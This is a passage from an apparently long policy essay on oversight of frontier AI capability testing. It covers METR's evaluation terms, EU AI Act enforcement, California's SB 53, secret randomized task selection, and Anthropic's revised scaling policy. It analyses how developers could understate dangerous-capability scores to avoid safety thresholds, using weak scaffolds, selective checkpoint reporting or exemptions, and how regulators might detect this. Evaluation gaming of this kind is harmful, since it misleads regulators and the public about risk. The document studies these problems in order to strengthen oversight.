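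In the road tests of diesel truck engines described earlier, the EPA chooses which engine families to test, and the manufacturers find the trucks and run the tests. A company therefore can't avoid testing its worst engine, though it still has some choice over which trucks it tests.

Europe tightened its oversight of carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal. Carmakers could already apply to any member state's approval authority, and approval there was valid throughout the European Union. National authorities competed for this work, so they had a reason to be lenient, like auditors in Gujarat. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, still lets carmakers choose where to apply. However, every country must now also test cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, or 50 tests for 2 million registrations. The European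 Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. It is hard to tell how much these changes have achieved, because Europe introduced its road test for emissions at around the same time.

The American Energy Star label for efficient appliances shows that self-certification can fail if nobody checks the claims. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented several companies and sought the label for 20 fictitious products. Fifteen got it, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. From 2011, products had to be tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an independent body. These bodies also retest at least 10% of models each year, including some bought from shops. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, as plants did in Gujarat, so the retests are an important safeguard.

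Regulators could also use a covert test like this one on AI evaluators, by giving them a model with a known but well-hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

### The terms on which outsiders test AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. In most outside tests of frontier models, the evaluator negotiates the terms with the developer. METR has published its terms in unusual detail.

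METR is funded mainly by donations and earns some income from advising the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This makes it financially more independent than the old Gujarat auditors, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models, which they give it in large amounts for free.

For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement under which Anthropic could remove sensitive information. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to removing sensitive details.

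METR's industry-wide report, produced after its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came closer to this. The companies had no right to approve it and saw a draft only a week before publication. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions.

Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of their information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left. METR would have published a report on the other four, and readers would not have known about the two that left. There is no evidence that any company left, but the pilot's terms would have kept a departure from the public.

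METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment as well as the terms. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These may be reasonable editorial choices, and METR stands by its conclusions. But even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be tactful if it expects to need a company's permission again.

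### What makes a tester independent

The Gujarat experiment changed several sources of pressure on auditors at once. Applied to METR's pilot, the same comparison shows how far AI testing has come and what is missing:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | The plant | Researchers, at random | METR and the company, by agreement |
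| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Who controls access? | The plant and auditor schedule visits | The same, but rechecks are unannounced | The company |
| Who releases the results? | The auditor reports to the plant and regulator | The same | METR, but companies can withhold their own information |
| Who can retest? | The regulator's inspectors | Inspectors and independent colleges | Only testers the company admits |

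Public discussion tends to focus on money. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have full control over what they write, and that do no other significant business with the companies. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings. But it would let a company choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues warn that fixed pay without random assignment lets an industrial plant look for a lenient auditor. An AI company can likewise refuse to rehire an evaluator because of its findings, even if the fee for the current contract is guaranteed.

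In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard for independence, can't deal with the pressure that comes from wanting future access. He also finds that it overlooks evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating. Rules on payment for the evaluation would not remove that temptation.

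Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. This objection seems stronger, since better disclosure would not answer it.

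*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator with that outlook might exaggerate a danger, while one that needs access might play it down, and these biases may not cancel out. The Forum's letter recommends using several evaluators and publishing their disagreements, which would at least let readers see how much the choice of evaluator matters.

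Control over access also determines which models outsiders can test. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with the developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and run without permission. Outsiders can test a closed model after release as paying customers, but only with its safeguards switched on.

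The right to publish often depends on timing too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI let outside evaluators publish without its approval after a model's release, if they had independently tested the released version. This freedom is useful, but by the time a model is released, OpenAI has already decided which safeguards it needs.

### Evaluators inside the company

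Since September 2026, several companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving a team of them "employee-like access", and compared this to regulators placing supervisors in banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

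Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator by the Forum's standards, because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and the safety laboratory Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choices but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

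Evaluators who work inside a company could solve one of the main problems with outside testing, which is that an outsider who retests the final model can't discover that the company tried ten checkpoints and reported one. An inside evaluator can discover this from internal messages and the full list of test runs. But the comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect, because a bank can't choose a more sympathetic supervisor or remove one, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement.

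Government testers depend less on the companies' goodwill for their income and careers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. However, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Claude Opus 4.6 by agreement with Anthropic rather than under a legal right, and Anthropic left the American centre's findings out of its system card. Public funding doesn't settle who controls access or who decides what to publish.

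### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the worst plants, but AI evaluators usually have no regulator to act on their findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined how companies responded to 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and other evaluators.

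The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Casper and his co-authors identified 211 adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and judged 179 of them to be significant risks. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

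These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing. The study counted a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, perhaps to avoid attention, would look the same as one that ignored it. Still, the study shows that outsiders usually can't check whether a test had any effect. A rule requiring companies to answer each serious finding within a set time would be an easy way to provide that information.

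### The costs of independence

Some secrecy in AI testing is justified. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read this material on the public's behalf, but they must also keep it secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can then spot a mistake or notice a company pressuring the team.

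Expertise is scarce and often comes from the AI companies themselves. A tester with no experience of frontier models may use a poor scaffold and report a low score in good faith. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, a method that would miss much of what today's agents can do. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. The two problems are linked, because a rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to an AI company would also exclude many of the best testers. Assigning evaluators at random from a qualified pool would let people with relevant experience take part but stop a company from picking the ones it prefers. With only a handful of qualified organisations, though, the same evaluator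 would soon be assigned to the same company again.

Thorough testing also takes time. METR began its official review of Anthropic's Risk Report on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final version on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A review that finishes after a model's release comes too late to affect that release. But if every release had to wait that long, the delay could cost a developer more than many of the safeguards that a threshold requires, and would give it another reason to keep models internal.

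The Gujarat rechecks avoided most of this delay. The auditors filed their reports on the usual schedule, and the colleges repeated only a fifth of the measurements, at unpredictable times. An AI regulator could similarly let developers release models based on their own tests, then have an outside team repeat a random sample of those tests using the team's own tasks and scaffold. That would work only for models that the developer can still restrict or withdraw after release.

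## What now limits developers' discretion over AI tests?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 limit how developers test their most advanced models and report the results. The EU rules cover most of the choices that can lower a score, and EU regulators can test models themselves and impose large fines. California mainly requires developers to publish their own rules, follow them and not mislead people about them. Neither law sets a standard test for dangerous abilities or a pass mark.

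### What European regulators can do

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's test documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

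The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office test a model, itself or through independent experts, if those documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can then require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

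*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such tests work. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer can't learn the questions and prepare its next model for them. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

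The AI Office's testing rights are much stronger than those of METR or AISI, which both test by agreement. But the AI Office has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and the Commission has to give the developer its reasons and a deadline when it requests access. The developer therefore knows a test is coming, unlike the plants in Gujarat that got surprise visits.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. It only has to show negligence, so it can also fine a developer for unintentional understatement.

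So far the Commission has mostly requested information from developers. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 1 September according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), which says they went to more than 30 companies. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

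### The Code of Practice

The detailed testing rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act.

Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must match the skill of likely attackers and the tools customers will have, so a company that sells its model with a powerful scaffold shouldn't test it with a much weaker one. Testers must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers to fix bugs and refusals, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most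 tests, while AISI had three to test Claude Opus 4.6.

The developer still decides which attackers to assume. For model theft, the Code describes one group of attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figures for people who misuse a model. With the same budget, they could afford roughly 100,000 attempts at a hacking task, at AISI's average cost of about $10 a run.

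The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported elicitation methods with the Code's standard. These methods include flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts at some weapons-related tasks. The disclosures help outsiders judge a test but don't show that the testers did enough.

The Code's rules on model versions are fairly strict. An assessment must cover the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. If a developer materially changes a released model, for example through further training or new tools, it must repeat the full assessment before selling the new version. It must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, so many small changes are less likely to add up unnoticed. But the full assessment is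 mainly a condition of release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may get only the lighter tests that the Code requires throughout development.

Signatories to the Code choose their own tasks and risk thresholds. The thresholds must be measurable and based on ability, and at least one must be above the model's current level. OpenAI's definition of Critical might not count as measurable, because it refers to "many" hardened systems. Developers also need a safety margin that allows for inadequate elicitation, but the Code doesn't say how large it must be. They have to finalise their framework at least two weeks before release, but they may already have most of the scores by then, so they can still set a threshold knowing the results.

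The reporting rules make it harder to hide unwelcome results. By the time of release, developers should normally give the AI Office an unredacted report with all the test results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", including how scores differ between versions. A developer that tested ten checkpoints could report only the lowest score if it could argue that the other nine were irrelevant.

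The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and 29 would raise that chance to 95%.

### An exemption that rewards a low score

Signatories must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless they search for qualified testers and find none. They are also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks they have already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must generally score no higher than the older one on a set of quick benchmarks.

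This creates a new notch. Suppose the older model scored 60, and the new one would score 66 with careful testing but scores 60 with an old scaffold. The developer can then avoid outside testing, the check most likely to reveal the missing six points. It can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk.

The Code provides some protection by requiring the developer to justify its claim to the AI Office, leave a margin for measurement error and have no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. But the developer runs the benchmarks itself. The exemption would be safer if an outside team ran them, which should take little time because the benchmarks are meant to be quick.

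### California's reliance on the developer's word

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The law therefore restricts elicitation and task choice only as far as the developer's own promises do. A company that promises to use 50 million tokens per attempt and uses 2 million has broken the law, but a promise of "appropriate" testing would leave it much more freedom. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

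When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. California addresses models that companies keep for internal use more directly than the Code does. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't see it.

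SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". In the earlier example, three companies understated the same model's score. The manager who ordered testers to use an old scaffold would have no good-faith defence. The testers who sincerely believed their result would have acted in good faith, but a court might still find it unreasonable that they stopped so early. The same applies to the company that gave two people one week to do the job.

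Someone would first have to tell the authorities how these companies ran their tests. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations, but an analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed this protection for contractors. When a company hires contractors for its most sensitive tests, some of the people who know the most about those tests therefore have less protection if they speak up.

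According to the same analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies to developers that make false statements or don't follow their own frameworks, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. The state's attorney general enforces it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains.

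In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Suppose a company with a turnover of $30 billion would save $100 million by keeping a model below a threshold. If it thinks only about the maximum fine for a single violation, the three rules compare as follows:

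| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 11% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Not even certainty would be enough |
| Schatz–Warner bill, for a violation lasting a year | $91 million | Not even certainty would be enough |

Regulators don't always impose the maximum, and the table leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and multiple violations. Even so, California's fine is too small to matter much to a company this size, except as official confirmation that it broke the law.

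*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as based on the idea that the state should trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

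SB 53 leaves a large gap because it gives state officials no right to test models, which the AI Office can do. Officials can compare a company's documents with its incident reports and with what employees tell them, but they can't find out whether better elicitation would have raised a score.

Ziosi adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. The federal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Its sponsors, both Democrats, could then reintroduce it in the next Congress. Uuk notes that Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

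### Disclosing judgment calls

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, a Tech Policy Press article, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even detailed reports can hide how much depended on a developer's judgment. She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, written by the AI Office, of the points where developers have to make such judgments, such as when to stop testing. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide as they liked.

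One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, which raised the model's biology score. OpenAI disclosed this but did not present it in the system card as a choice about which kind of error to prefer.

A standard list would let the AI Office compare developers and notice if one always stopped testing earlier than the rest. The list wouldn't prevent bad choices. A company could probably give a plausible reason for each one, but it would have to put those reasons in writing, and under European law it could be fined if they were misleading.

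### Secret tests chosen at random

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a tester can stop a developer from preparing only for the test. The paper assumes that many tasks matter to society but that the tester knows only some of them. The tester announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds its AI model, and the tester then publishes a score. The developer wants the highest possible score.

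If the tester publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The researchers prove that such a list can't guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter.

Suppose instead that the tester keeps its list secret and draws one task at random after the developer has built the model. The developer's best strategy is to maximise its average score across all the tasks it thinks might come up, giving more weight to the likelier ones. These may include tasks the tester has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what is on the list.

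How well this works depends on the developer's expectations. Truong and colleagues prove that the result falls short of the best possible one by at most 4 × B × D, where B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on a single task, and D measures how far the developer's expectations differ from the tasks' real importance.

For example, suppose three tasks account for 50%, 30% and 20% of what matters, but the developer thinks their chances of being drawn are 55%, 30% and 15%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, and D is half their sum, or 0.05. If scores run from 0 to 100, the shortfall is at most 4 × 100 × 0.05, or 20 points. Once D reaches 0.25, the limit is 100 points, which is the whole scale, so the theorem no longer restricts the shortfall.

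Repeating the exercise also reveals more of the secret. If each round reveals k of the N tasks, the limit on the shortfall after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks, the fraction kt/(kt + N) reaches 9% after ten rounds if the tester uses four tasks each time, and 44% if it uses 32. But the standard deviation of a score based on four tasks is nearly three times that of a score based on 32.

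The researchers propose to keep adding tasks in areas that the test has neglected. In a simulation based on a set of exam-style questions, the shortfall kept growing without these additions, but rose at first and then fell with them.

A developer near a capability threshold wants a low score, so it would try to minimise its average score across the tasks it expected. Random secret tests would still help if the developer could lower that average only by making the model less dangerous. For example, if it removed papers on one family of viruses from the training data, the model might be tested on another family, so the developer would have to remove dangerous knowledge more broadly.

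Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from lowering its score on all of them by using a poor scaffold or allowing too few attempts. So the outside team also has to do its own elicitation, with the kind of access that European law now allows. The Commission's power to switch off logging would then help keep the tasks secret for later rounds.

### Fixing the plan and recording every run

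Neither law requires developers to commit to a test plan before they see any results. Such a plan could specify the checkpoints, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, how to combine the scores, and what result would count as crossing the threshold. A developer that gave its plan to a regulator before testing began could no longer pick the lowest of several honestly obtained results.

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because the best methods changed too quickly. A plan could allow for this by setting a minimum, so that testers could freely add better tools or more attempts but would need the regulator's agreement to do less than they had promised. Only the rule for combining the results would have to stay fixed.

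A regulator can't enforce a plan without knowing about every run. The Code requires developers to report "relevant" results but lets them decide which results are relevant. A stricter rule would require a confidential log of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones, with the checkpoint and settings used for each. The regulator could compare the log with the company's computing records. If a company logged 300 runs at about $10 each but its records showed $30,000 of computing for the same test, it would have to explain the other $27,000. Much of that might be harmless debugging, so the log should include debugging runs and label them.

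### Comparing danger scores with other scores

A regulator could also check whether a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities fit with the rest of its performance. Suppose models with similar programming scores average 62 on a hacking test, with a standard deviation of 5, and a new model scores 47. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one model in 700 would score that low by chance.

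A developer might have a good reason for an unusually low score, such as having deliberately removed hacking material from the training data. A low score should therefore lead to a retest, not a fine. If the regulator retested every model that scored more than two standard deviations below the average, this would include about one in 44 models from honest developers, which seems a reasonable burden.

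The regulator could compare test conditions in the same way. If a company advertises what its model can do with 50 million tokens but allows it only 2 million in a hacking test, the company should have to explain the difference. A signatory to the Code would find that difference hard to defend, because the Code requires it to test the model with the tools and settings it expects customers to use.

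These comparisons take little work because they rely mostly on figures that companies already publish. Like the floor based on programming scores suggested earlier, they work less well for biological weapons. They also can't reveal a weakness that all developers' tests share. If every company stops its hacking tests at 2 million tokens, the average will be too low and no model will stand out, so the regulator would need at least a few results from outside teams with larger token budgets.

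## Would cheaper crossings make reports more honest?

Outside tests, secret tasks and logs of every run make it harder to understate a score without getting caught. A company or regulator could instead reduce what a developer loses by reporting a high score. Anthropic did this in the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Holden Karnofsky led.

### Karnofsky's account

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky credits the old policy with one partial success. The policy required Anthropic to make its filters against chemical and biological weapons hard to bypass, which was an ambitious but achievable goal. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated largely because the company had publicly set the goal.

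The next thresholds implied a need to protect models against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought this couldn't be done in time without something close to a pause, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He writes that declaring a crossing could have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to declare that safeguards were on track. But he adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

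This is unusually direct testimony that people feel pressure when they apply a threshold that triggers burdensome obligations. But it comes from an insider defending a change he led, and he doesn't identify any decision that the pressure affected. He also can't easily rule out that it affected some, because people usually find their own conclusions reasonable even when their judgment is motivated. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes a second employee, Drake Thomas, who also supported the rewrite and thought the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics".

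### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause and turned security against state-level thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept its existing protections.

Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds. The old policy had one threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and GovAI found no explanation for this.

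In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports that also cover some internal models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see an almost unredacted version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

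Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In April it clarified that the automated research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause, and it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

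Anthropic's July version added another exclusion to the automated research threshold, for cases where AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It also now guarantees the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can notice a misleading redaction. Anthropic still listed this version as the latest on 2 December.

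### For and against the rewrite

Karnofsky argues that under the old policy, every Risk Report would have had to show either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. Now a report can simply describe the risk. He also expects staff to work harder towards goals they can reach. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's plan to build a method for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company finished in October, almost three months early, but it had set the goal and judged the result itself.

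GovAI also preferred the rewrite to the main alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but then it might have fallen behind less careful companies. It could also have kept the promise and used an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger.

The main objection is that frank reports may not change what Anthropic does. thezvi concedes that a report is more likely to be honest if it can't block a release, but complains that nothing else in the policy can block one either. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it decides whether the argument is strong. GovAI warns that the company will be "grading its own homework", and that rivals may use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing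 comparable reports.

Oliver Habryka, a critic whom thezvi quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi argues that people relied on such assurances, and that Anthropic should face consequences for breaking them even if the new policy is better.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have paused. If not, the old promise distorted its assessments and gave the public little protection. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely. thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic made a long and costly pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced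 models so that safety measures could keep up. It is too early to say how long the pause will last or what it will cost, and a company that stops releasing models can still develop them.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

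OpenAI therefore starts with strict duties that it may relax, while Anthropic now starts with lighter ones and may add more. If Anthropic has a clear lead and is about to build a model past the automated research threshold, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards. thezvi points out that these promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards.

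OpenAI's clause reduces the burden of crossing a threshold only after another company has crossed it. The first company to cross still faces the full burden, so the clause doesn't reduce its incentive to understate its results. A company just behind might do better to understate its results for a few months, then report that it has crossed once a careless rival has released a model. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead has a similar problem, because the company can avoid the delay by concluding that its lead is small.

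### One large step or several small ones

A policy can also keep the full set of duties but introduce them gradually, as the Federal Reserve has proposed for bank capital. In the earlier example, crossing a threshold cost a developer 100, lowering the score to avoid it cost 2, and getting caught doing so cost 500. Suppose a regulator replaces that threshold with five, spaced ten points apart, each adding duties that cost 20. A developer whose model scores above all five still pays 100 in total.

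If a developer can lower its score by eight points, it can get below only one of these lines. Whether it does so depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Average cost of understating | One line (saves 100) | Five lines (saves 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | Understates | Understates |
| 10% | 52 | Understates | Reports honestly |
| 25% | 127 | Reports honestly | Reports honestly |

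With the smaller steps, a 3.6% chance of detection is enough to deter the developer, down from 19.6%. But if the chance is only 2%, the developer still isn't deterred, and the smaller steps just add more thresholds to stay below. With one threshold, only developers whose models score up to eight points above it can benefit from reporting a score below it. Five thresholds make the range of scores that can benefit five times as wide, although each developer avoids only a fifth of the cost.

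Small steps also fail if a developer can lower a model's score by many points at once. If the lines are at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, a weak scaffold that lowers the score by 45 points could take a model from 82 to 37 and save the developer the full 100. Drops this large are realistic, since AISI's results suggest that a small token budget can cut a model's measured time horizon to a seventh. The regulator must also keep the penalty high. If it reduced the penalty to 100 because each violation was smaller, the chance of detection needed would rise again to 18%.

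One way to limit large drops is to make better testing the duty at the lowest threshold. Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it turned a threshold for autonomous AI into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get further tests, and the company would speed up its work on safeguards, but stricter protections would not apply automatically. Version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower of the two research thresholds, which was a move away from small steps. Anthropic now says adding earlier thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible, and thezvi wants one between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and a doubling of AI progress.

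### Reversing the burden of proof

Another approach is to apply the safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Karnofsky describes a large "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low but also can't persuade others that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic adopted its precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Applying the safeguards by default would cover models in the grey zone, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would exempt them, possibly for years.

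A weak test is cheap, and it helps the developer if failing to find a dangerous ability is enough for an exemption. If the developer instead has to show that the ability is unlikely, a weak test may leave it with the full set of duties. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and exempts the model only if a test that doesn't find the ability reduces this chance to 10% or less. The developer then has to show that its test would detect the ability at least 89% of the time in a model that had it.

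Anthropic's experience shows the limits of this approach. From October 2024 its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. That rule was in force when the company relied on its staff survey to rule out a crossing by Opus 4.6, and when Karnofsky felt the pressure he describes. Anthropic had to meet the burden of proof, but it also decided whether it had met that burden, and at the highest thresholds failing to do so could have halted its work.

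Requiring developers to prove that a model is harmless is likely to work better if someone else judges the case and the developer could withstand a ruling against it. Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Karnofsky suggests a system inspired by the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. However, some harmless models would carry expensive safeguards because nobody could prove them harmless. That may be acceptable for filters on questions about pathogens, but it is much harder to justify for a pause of several years.

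### Have Anthropic's reports become franker?

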